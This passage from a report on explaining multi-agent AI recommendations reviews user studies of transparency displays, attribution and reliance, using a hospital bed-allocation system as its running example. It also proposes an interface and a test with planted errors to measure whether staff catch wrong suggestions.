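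Engelmann and colleagues demonstrated RV4JaCa in a case study on bed allocation. They argue that monitoring leads to warranted confidence, but they did not test whether the monitor improved users' understanding of the system or made users more confident in correct suggestions and less confident in wrong ones.

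## Choosing how much to show, when and in what form

An operator who asks about bed 201a could receive the assistant's reasons, the ontology agent's rules, the optimiser's constraints, the full trace and the monitor's proofs. Nobody on a busy shift would read all of that, so designers have to choose what to show, when to show it, and whether to use text, diagrams or pictures.

Many existing tools leave the choice to the reader. In *From Conversation to Orchestration*, Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six systems for building or running teams of language-model agents. Five are for developers only, and most show the agents' work as a running log. Even the 13 builders whom Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted different things, so asking users what they prefer isn't enough to decide what to show. Giving people different displays and testing how well they judge the results is more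 informative.

### What people miss in a full log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) did this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, which Schömbs and colleagues describe as the user interface for Magentic-One, the hand-designed team of agents that produced some of the failed runs in Who&When. Magentic-UI shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser.

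In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. The agents had to put a pizza in an online basket, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could correct the agents at any time, but the result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

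Most of the errors were easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the system could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it although the browser showed two.

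Participants complained that the text was long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the system was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result anyway.

### Steps, sources or requirements

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand:

- **A flowchart** showed the main actions in order.
- **Citations** gave a short written justification, with links from its key phrases to screenshots.
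- **Requirements and assumptions** listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, and then the decisions the system had made without instructions, for example that the family would bring no guests to the museum.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were right. They could always open the full log as well.

| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers identified | Average time per answer |
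|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own tasks, so the list of requirements may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. People also spent longer on the list.

Participants' comments still suggest a reason to take the result seriously. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps looked reasonable. But a sensible series of steps can contain a mistake, and a flowchart doesn't show what happens inside each step. A flowchart for bed 201a would show a database query, a check by the ontology agent and a search by the optimiser, and it would look just as orderly if the patient's record listed the wrong level of care.

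XAgen's users liked its flowchart more than any other feature. They were trying to repair a team of agents, so they needed to know which agent acted when. An operator deciding whether to accept or reject a proposed bed has a different task and may not need that information.

The list of requirements also had a drawback. Some participants felt lost without the order of events, and they went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. They liked the assumptions best, and two participants used them to find errors. One also praised the list for showing what the system had failed to find, because the other displays made the result look more certain than it was.

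### A faster display that caught no more errors

The researchers then built a display around the requirements and assumptions. It marked a requirement with a green tick if the system had met it, a yellow question mark if the system could not determine whether it had, or a red cross if the system had found evidence against it. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant passage of the log and the matching screenshot.

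Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and this time the researchers balanced the tasks between the displays. In the table, confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7. The counts follow from the paper's percentages and average ratings, but the paper does not report them.

| | Original display | New display |
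|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. For the time to catch a wrong answer, this gives

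(229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 = −0.67,

and a correction for small samples brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Over all the answers, the saving in time was smaller (−0.29). The effect on accuracy was only 0.18, and all of it came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the original display.

The most worrying result is the effect on confidence when people missed an error, which was 0.85. Participants were clearly less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones with the original display, but about equally sure of both with the new one. Average confidence had gone up, but how confident people were in an answer they accepted no longer helped to show whether it was right.

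These are small numbers. Participants missed 11 errors with each display, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saved includes zero. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays. An operator with a queue of patients would not have the option of doing the task themselves.

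The researchers suspect that the green ticks raised confidence. A requirement got a tick whenever the system's own log recorded it as met, even if that was false. A hospital could reduce the problem by taking each status from the patient's record instead of an agent's message, but a tick would still look convincing if the record were wrong. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

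### Supervising several robots: an older result

Research on this question predates language-model agents, and its early results were more encouraging. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided what an agent might show its supervisor into three levels. They adapted these from an account of how people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The hospital examples are invented.

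| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, its current state and the action it proposes | "I suggest 201a for Patient8." |
| 2 | Its reasons, including the constraints it took into account | "No bed met the nurse's restriction until the nurse relaxed the age-group rule." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | "This would leave no intensive care bed for an emergency tonight." |

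Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested levels of agent transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended two plans in order of preference. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions. Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more when it added its reasons and predictions, with no measurable rise in workload or response time.

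Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) later reviewed such experiments and came to a similar conclusion. For people who supervise agents or respond to their proposals, transparency seemed to improve performance without adding to mental workload.

Two differences probably explain why the studies of Magentic-UI turned out less well. The robot supervisors read a few sentences and symbols about each plan, not a log of every click. And the agent's mistakes came from lacking information that the supervisors had, such as the commander's intentions, so they could see from its reasons what it had left out. A bed manager who knows that a ward is about to close could use the agent's reasons in the same way, but a manager who has never seen Patient8 could not use them to discover that the record is out of date.

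### Showing which agent did what

In a system with several agents, the screen could also show which agents contributed. In *Who Did What?*, Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with avatars, small pictures that represent the agents. They drew ten figures with props to suggest a speciality, such as a magnifying glass for finding information, and collected 91 usable sets of ratings. Six figures clearly conveyed the intended speciality. People tended to think that the figure meant for summarising documents was for improving them.

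In the main experiment, participants used a working team of agents for four office tasks. Each person saw one of four versions:

| | Low detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A note naming the agents used | A note naming the agents and what each was for |
| Avatars | One picture that merged the agents' props, beside the whole answer | A separate picture beside each agent's contribution |

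The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the responses of 121. They found no significant differences between the versions in satisfaction with the explanations, change in trust, or mental workload. A further analysis found that the results were at least twice as likely if the versions had no effect as if they had one. With about 30 people per version, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

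The 20 interviewees were more positive, at least about separate avatars, which helped them tell the contributions apart and go straight to the one they needed. They mostly saw the merged picture as decoration. Some found the detailed text confusing or ignored it, and many who saw only a short note thought they were dealing with a single agent.

The interviews do not show that the avatars themselves helped. The version with separate avatars also divided the answer into parts, while the others gave one combined answer, so people may have liked the division. A plain heading above each part might have worked just as well.

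Showing which agents contributed to an answer can also raise confidence for a bad reason. One interviewee said that if all the angles checked out, the answer was probably true. But all the agents ran on the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they could easily have made the same mistake. Participants rated the explanations lowest on whether they helped them judge the system's accuracy.

A bed manager can telephone a nurse and look at a chart, so it is much more useful to tell them that the exception came from a nurse and the level of care from a record last changed at 13:20 than to show them a picture of the optimiser. Rapp and colleagues did not test this kind of attribution, so the preference for naming sources over agents is a guess.

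### Updates while the user waits

When a team of agents needs time to produce an answer, it can stay silent until it finishes or report each step. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in *What Are You Doing?*, a study in which 45 employees of a car company sat in a model of a car and gave spoken requests to an assistant. In one task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, check the battery, add a charging stop if necessary and start navigation.

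The assistant followed a script, so its answers and their timing were the same for everyone. In the silent version, it acknowledged the request and then said nothing until it had the result. In the other version, it gave an update every five seconds, aloud and on a display, on what it was doing or had found. Each task took either 26 or 45 seconds, and this was the same in both versions. Participants did half the tasks while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

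Participants rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale when it gave updates, a large effect. Trust rose by about 0.3 points and workload fell by about 4 points out of 100, both small effects. Participants said several short messages were easier to take in than one long one. Because the scripted assistant always completed the task, the experiment cannot show whether the extra trust would be warranted in a system that makes mistakes.

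Whether any of this applies to beds depends partly on how long the search takes. Kirmayr and colleagues cite an older rule of thumb that people stop paying attention after waiting about ten seconds. If the optimiser answers within two seconds, progress messages would only be clutter. An interim result is worth showing even in a fast system if the operator can act on it. For instance, an operator who sees that no bed meets the nurse's restriction can ask the nurse to relax it.

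In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They expected the detail to return when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. The assistant in the experiment did not adapt its level of detail, so the results do not show how well this would work.

Reducing detail simply because a bed manager has come to trust the system would be risky in a hospital, since bed managers rarely find out about its mistakes. It seems safer to base the level of detail on the case. A routine bed assignment that meets every rule could have a two-line explanation, while one that depends on an exception would always come with the details.

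### Asking before acting

The system can also ask for approval before it acts. Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, had employees in Germany request a business trip through a chatbot. One version filed the request as soon as it had enough information. The other first showed the details and waited for the user to confirm them. Participants then rated the chatbot on trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The results cover 462 people, although the abstract reports 451.

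The five ratings taken together differed slightly between the versions (p = 0.047). If confirmation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in just under 5 per cent of such experiments. No single rating differed significantly, not even transparency or autonomy, where one might have expected confirmation to matter most.

So people do not seem to like a chatbot much more or less because it asks before acting. But asking is mainly meant to stop wrong actions, and Hennekeuser and colleagues did not measure whether anyone corrected a wrong detail. Participants were also filing a trip for a fictional employee, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

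The bed-allocation system has to ask the operator, because hospital staff rejected automatic allocation. Its designers still have to decide which answers the operator can give. In the first study of Magentic-UI, some participants disliked being able only to accept or reject an action, and wanted to propose an alternative. They liked it when the system asked about something they had left unclear, especially if it grouped its questions into one interruption. For Patient8, the assistant could ask about the exception and the level of care together.

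People can intervene even earlier by editing the plan before the agents carry it out. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* treats this as a trade-off between effort, control and risk. For a single bed, the steps hardly vary, so editing them would waste time. But an operator who has to move thirty patients out of a flooded ward might well want to set the priorities first.

### Fitting the detail to the task

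No fixed amount of detail is likely to suit everyone. In a 2026 study, Pareek, Govers, Kollerup and their co-authors had people use five versions of a multi-agent interface to look up information and solve logic problems. How much participants wanted to see depended on the task, the interface, their knowledge of the subject and how much they trusted AI in general. They also weighed the benefit of seeing more of the process against the effort of following it. The study was qualitative, so it describes what participants thought of the displays but cannot show which led to the best judgements.

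People also don't always prefer shorter explanations, as Winikoff found with contrastive ones. The usual compromise is a short first screen with details people can open, which participants in the second study of Magentic-UI asked for. This works only if the first screen shows whatever would make people want to look further. If it shows only "201a is suitable", few operators will open the details and discover the exception.

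### A screen for bed 201a

The screen below puts the doubtful points first and does not show the agents. It is organised around requirements and assumptions because these did best in the second study of Magentic-UI. This design carries a risk, since a similar display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The screen therefore has no ticks or overall score, though nobody has tested whether leaving them out prevents this.

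The times and the telephone number are invented.

| Part of the screen | What the operator reads | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's needs, before any suggestion appears | "Patient8: adult, female, surgical, intensive care. Record last changed at 13:20. Is this still right?" | Kunar's experiments on searching an image before the software's marks appear. Using the idea for beds is a guess. |
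| Suggestion | "201a, for arrival between 19:00 and 20:30." | Guess |
| Assumption | "The nurse relaxed the age-group rule for 202b at 14:10, and agreed at 14:13 that this search could use the exception too." | Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues valued assumptions, and some found errors with them. |
| Not known | "Infection: the system has no rule for this. Cleaning: no record. Call the ward on 4417." | The same participants wanted to see what the system had failed to find. Placing this above the rules that the bed meets is a guess. |
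| Rules that the bed meets | "Speciality, sex, level of care, room size", in plain text | Leaving out the ticks is a guess, based on the researchers' suspicion that ticks raised confidence in wrong answers. |
| Links | Each line opens the record or message it came from. | People caught errors faster with a display that had such links, but this could be chance, and the display had other new features. |
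| Alternatives | "Why not another bed?" opens "A search without the exception found no bed." | Miller's survey found that people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. |
| Agents | No names or pictures, only a link to the full trace | Rapp and colleagues found no measurable difference between ways of showing the agents. Leaving them out completely is a guess. |
| Progress | Nothing for the first ten seconds, unless the operator has to decide something | Kirmayr and colleagues found that updates made waits of 26 and 45 seconds seem shorter. The ten-second limit is a rule of thumb. |
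| Buttons | "Book 201a", "Ask the nurse", "Change a requirement" | Users of Magentic-UI wanted more choices than accepting or rejecting. The particular buttons are a guess. |

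## Testing whether users' confidence is warranted

Many of the design choices for the bed 201a screen are guesses, so the hospital would need to test the screen on people, showing them some wrong suggestions among the right ones.

The system's wrong suggestions matter most in a test of users' confidence. If every suggestion is right, users who accept everything do best, so the explanation that scores best could be the one that stops people from checking.

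### An example with 100 recommendations

Suppose a hospital tests two kinds of explanation on 100 bed recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Persuasive explanations give plausible reasons for every recommendation. Diagnostic explanations include details that tend to differ between right and wrong recommendations, such as the age of the patient's record. For simplicity, assume that users who reject a right recommendation choose a worse bed, while users who reject a wrong one find a suitable bed.

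| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 68 | 12 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanations | 76 | 17 | 79 |
| Diagnostic explanations | 76 | 5 | 91 |
| Always accepting | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Users decide correctly when they accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one. Without explanations, they make 68 + 8 = 76 correct decisions.

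By this count, persuasive explanations are an improvement, but users catch only 3 of the 20 errors, down from 8. The hospital would have done slightly better by booking every bed the system suggested. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why always accepting the system's suggestions is a useful comparison. People can improve just by following an AI system that is more accurate than they are unaided, so an improvement does not show that they contribute anything.

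Whether 79 is better than 76 also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If accepting a wrong recommendation is c times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the total harm is 12 + 12c without explanations and 4 + 17c with persuasive ones, so persuasive explanations do more harm when c is above 1.6. Putting an infectious patient in a shared room is surely more than 1.6 times as harmful as missing a slightly better bed.

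The result would also change if the system became less accurate. In the example, persuasive explanations raise acceptance of right recommendations from 85 to 95 per cent and of wrong ones from 60 to 85 per cent. At those rates, they increase the number of correct decisions only if the system is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. If a hospital reorganised its wards without updating the rules, the system's accuracy could fall below that level, and explanations that had seemed to help would lead to fewer correct decisions.

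### What to measure

A test should report how often users accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, because a single acceptance rate combines the two. Researchers call accepting wrong recommendations over-reliance and rejecting right ones under-reliance.

Even these rates don't show what the advice changed, since a manager who books the right bed might have chosen it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on how people rely on AI advice. In 20 of them, researchers had participants decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This makes it possible to calculate two rates:

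relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right decision ÷ times the user was right at first and the advice was wrong

For example, a manager might at first choose badly in 30 of the 80 cases where the system is right, and switch to the bed it recommends in 21 of those 30. Her relative AI reliance is then 70 per cent. If she at first chooses well in 10 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, but keeps her choice in only 4 of those 10, her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. An explanation that raises the first figure and lowers the second has made her more likely to follow the system whether it is right or wrong.

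Confidence needs its own measure. If users state it as a probability, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability that the recommendation is right − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Take again the ten recommendations of which eight are right. An operator who is 70 per cent sure of every one scores 0.17, and so does an operator who is 90 per cent sure of every one. An operator who is 90 per cent sure of the right ones and 30 per cent sure of the wrong ones scores 0.026. The score therefore gives no credit for the higher confidence in itself, but a great deal for telling right from wrong.

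Questionnaires about trust can still help, for instance to find out why staff avoid a system that would be useful to them. But Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system merely because it agrees with them, so questionnaires can't replace a record of decisions.

### Winikoff's experiment with people

Winikoff tested the explanations that his method derives from a goal-plan tree. He recruited participants online and assigned each to one of three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust. That left 104, an average of about 35 per group.

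Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a drone that helps in search and rescue, each describing a situation and what the system did. In one, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The contrastive explanation gives only the missing mixer as the reason, while the full explanation adds the robot's goals of making pancake mix and making pancakes.

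After each scenario, participants said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who received explanations also rated the quality and level of detail of the explanations, and how well they understood the system. Participants completed a longer trust questionnaire after the third scenario for each system. The table gives the median answers to this questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5.

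| Explanations | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last row has two values because Winikoff gives the medians for full explanations as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage, and swaps them in the next. One passage is presumably wrong, but full explanations have the lowest median for both systems either way.

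People trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

Answers to whether the system had done the right thing followed a similar pattern. In the first two scenarios, belief that it had was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. In the third and fourth, people who received full explanations were less likely to think so than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complicated lower trust.

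The groups did not differ in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail. Contrastive explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one of six scenarios, which could easily be chance. If explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26 per cent of the time.

At the end, all participants compared both kinds of explanation for every scenario. They preferred the contrastive version in the first two scenarios and the full version in the next two, with no clear preference in the last two. The choice of foil, the alternative that the explanation rules out, may be the reason. In the third scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. That answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but omits that the first side was done. In the fourth,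 the drone heads for a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging because it was not at the station, which omits the low battery.

The full explanations may have another problem besides length. In the last two drone scenarios, the drone is asked to deliver supplies, but the printed explanation refers to guiding the first responder. An attentive participant might well have trusted the drone less after reading that.

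A more basic limit is that both systems behaved properly in every scenario, so more trust was appropriate and the doubts that full explanations raised were unjustified. The experiment cannot show whether either kind of explanation would have helped people notice a mistake. Contrastive explanations could help, or they could lead people to trust a faulty robot as readily as a sound one.

### What explanations do to decisions

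Larger studies have measured people's decisions, usually with a single AI adviser. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (a standardised difference of 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.23). Adding explanations made no significant difference.

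These results describe older AI systems, but one pattern probably still matters. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, people's involvement lowered its performance. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55 per cent of the reviews right alone and 69 per cent with the AI. For birds, they got 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. An explanation that helps a bed manager with nine years' experience might therefore not help a new one.

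Later experiments are worryingly similar to the example with persuasive explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |

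The small fall in the last column could be due to chance. Overall, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, because people followed the advice more often and most of it was right. Even the most successful group got only 66.9 per cent of its decisions right, whereas always accepting the advice would have given 75 per cent.

Half the participants also saw two separate assessments, one from the car's photographs and one from its specifications, which is close to showing a bed manager what each agent concluded. Seeing these assessments led people to accept more of the correct advice but reject less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent instead of 41.9). The display influenced people only when the two assessments agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. Participants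 could not have known this, so it was reasonable for them to treat agreement as a good sign, but doing so led them to accept more wrong advice.

Explanations can increase users' reliance on a model without improving their accuracy, even when the tone is neutral. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model, and some also read its explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style improved accuracy. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in reliance, while extremely persuasive ones slowed people down. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions appeared to rise at least as much as reliance on right ones.

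Confidence can also rise when decisions don't improve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test in which people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after reading its explanation. Their confidence grew over the stages, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display had a similar fault, leaving people about equally sure of the right and wrong answers they accepted.

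### When explanations have helped

Some of the results are positive. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the supervisors knew things that their agent did not, and they chose better plans when it gave its reasons.

Feedback may be another condition. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis ever found out if their decisions were correct. Only 10 of the papers included any participants who got this feedback. The table compares the performance of people who had AI explanations with that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

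| | Standardised difference | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

People plausibly need to learn which explanations accompany mistakes before they can use them. But none of the studies with feedback varied it within the same experiment, and they may have differed from the studies without feedback in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not help. Each participant made only 26 decisions, including practice, which may have been too few to learn from.

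The content of an explanation also affects whether people rely on advice appropriately. Raees and Papangelis list methods that reduced inappropriate reliance, including explanations that set out a logical argument, second opinions, and designs that make people think before accepting advice. Explanations that showed similar examples or listed the most important features had no effect. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found in 2025 that contrastive explanations can improve people's decision-making skills if the explanations address mistakes people are likely to make. That fits Winikoff's results, where contrastive explanations fared worst when they answered a question nobody would have asked.

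### Blaming the wrong agent

When a system has several agents, users can notice that something went wrong but correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people who played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use to defend the player's ship, and the other recommended how many to use to attack the enemy's. Players had five aircraft to allocate and made one decision a minute for up to seven minutes. Each decision limited their later options.

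The defence adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and all together. Players usually scored higher if they sent them later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks affected scores less. Yet after a bad game, many players left their defence as it was and delayed their attacks instead, while after a good game they mostly kept attacking early.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they inferred the blame from what players did. Some players may have held back their attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, a sensible idea even if it didn't work. Players also saw a running score, so they got some feedback before the end. The advisers gave no reasons for their advice, only a confidence score for half the players, so the study did not test whether explanations would have helped.

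Bed managers would find it even harder to learn from results. If a patient has to move at midnight because the database agent read an outdated level of care, the manager may conclude that the optimiser chooses bad beds and start rejecting its suggestions, while still believing the records. A questionnaire might then show about the right level of overall trust in the system, although the manager trusts the optimiser too little and the database agent too much.

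### Letting an agent act and taking its advice

People who use several agents also have to decide whether to let an agent act without checking it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this decision alongside ordinary advice in a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, which chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents.

On some questions, an AI teammate could answer on its own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. To prevent this, teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than was ideal in hindsight. Another 18 per cent came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a twenty-question game.

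On other questions, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8 per cent of the time with their first answers and 81.7 per cent with their final ones. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6 per cent. The teams beat this because they were sometimes right at first when neither agent was, and sometimes worked out the right answer after their own first answer and both agents' answers had been wrong.

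Overall, teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a right answer from an agent, and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent of cases. Agreement on a wrong answer made both mistakes more common. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5 per cent of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer in more than 10 per cent of cases.

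Explanations that cited specific clues from the question seemed to help players, who gave up wrong answers 12 per cent more often when given one. Players were also drawn to explanations with quotations, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the agents that cited clues may simply have been better agents.

When agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time early on and 75.0 per cent later. But the players were skilled and soon found out whether an answer had scored, so bed managers might not improve in the same way.

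### A test for the bed-allocation system

The hospital should compare at least three versions of the system that make the same suggestions: one with no explanation, one with the assistant's current explanation, and one with the new screen. If the hospital compared only the two explanations, it could choose the better one even if both do harm.

Participants should be people who allocate beds, including some who are new to the job. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 papers relied on people without expertise in the task.

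Suppose staff reject 40 per cent of wrong suggestions without explanations, and the hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² = 94

judgements of wrong suggestions for each version. If each person judges eight, their judgements will resemble one another, because some people are more sceptical than others. Assuming a modest correlation of 0.1, the hospital should multiply by 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, which gives 160 judgements, or 20 people per version. Detecting a rise of only 10 points would take about 82 people per version.

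Few hospitals have 60 bed managers, so several hospitals would have to take part. Alternatively, each manager could use all three versions on different cases, in varying order. This needs fewer people, but what they learn from one version may affect how they use the next.

**Cases.** Each person could judge 32 suggestions, of which 8 are wrong. Experts who do not see the system's advice should decide beforehand which beds are suitable. The errors should come from different parts of the system:

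| Planted error | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The record lists minimal care, but the patient now needs intensive care | Whether users check how old the record is |
| The assistant uses an exception that the nurse has withdrawn | Whether users notice that the permission no longer holds |
| Three agents agree because they all read the same outdated record | Whether agreement makes users too confident |
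| The patient has an infection, and the system has no rule for it | Whether an explanation reassures users about something the system never checked |
| The language service mistakes 202b for 203b | Whether users notice that the answer is about another bed |

A test should pair each kind of wrong suggestion with a correct one that looks similar, such as a suggestion based on an old record that is still accurate. Otherwise, users could learn to reject every suggestion based on an old record and appear to have excellent judgement. The system itself should generate the explanations for wrong suggestions, because researchers who write them by hand may include hints that the real system would not give.

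Errors may be rarer in real use than the one in four in the test. The hospital can correct for this by applying the acceptance rates from the test to the actual error rate, as in the example with 100 recommendations. The correction is approximate, because people who rarely see errors tend to check less carefully.

Participants first choose a bed themselves, then see the suggestion and make a final decision. Choosing first may itself improve their judgement, as it did in Kunar's experiments with mammograms. If operators will normally see the suggestion straight away, some participants should see it straight away too. The test should also include a realistic queue of patients, because people with unlimited time may check everything.

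| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of right and wrong suggestions, separately | Do explanations help people discriminate, or only make them agree more? |
| Changes between the first choice and the final decision | What did the advice change? |
| Stated probability that the suggestion is right | Is confidence higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones? |
| The agent or record that the user thinks was at fault | Do users blame the part that failed? |
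| Time per decision | Could staff keep this up on a busy shift? |
| Ratings of trust and satisfaction | Will staff want to use the system? |

Before the test begins, it would help to ask participants how much they trust technology. In Winikoff's experiment, trust in technology correlated moderately with trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and somewhat less with trust in the drone (0.38), so chance differences in trust in technology between small groups could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

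The hospital should write down in advance what would count as success. For example, it could require that staff reject clearly more of the wrong suggestions, and that the share of right suggestions they accept fall by no more than 2 percentage points. Confirming such a small margin would take more participants than the number calculated above. The screen has failed if satisfaction rises but error detection does not.

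People may behave differently after six months of use than in a test lasting an hour or two. To study the effects after deployment, the hospital could introduce the explanations ward by ward in random order and compare wards with and without them during the same weeks.

Each month, reviewers should check a random sample of suggestions, including ones that staff rejected and ones that raised no warning. If they looked only at complaints, they would miss errors that nobody noticed. They should judge each suggested bed without knowing what the operator did, then tell staff which suggestions were wrong and which agent or record was responsible. This would give bed managers some of the feedback that quiz players get automatically.

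Rising acceptance and shorter decision times could mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking. To tell the difference, the hospital can repeat the planted errors in training sessions, never with real patients. Some of those sessions should have no AI advice, to check whether staff can still allocate beds when the system is down. Any major change to the rules, the wards or the language model is a reason to repeat the test.
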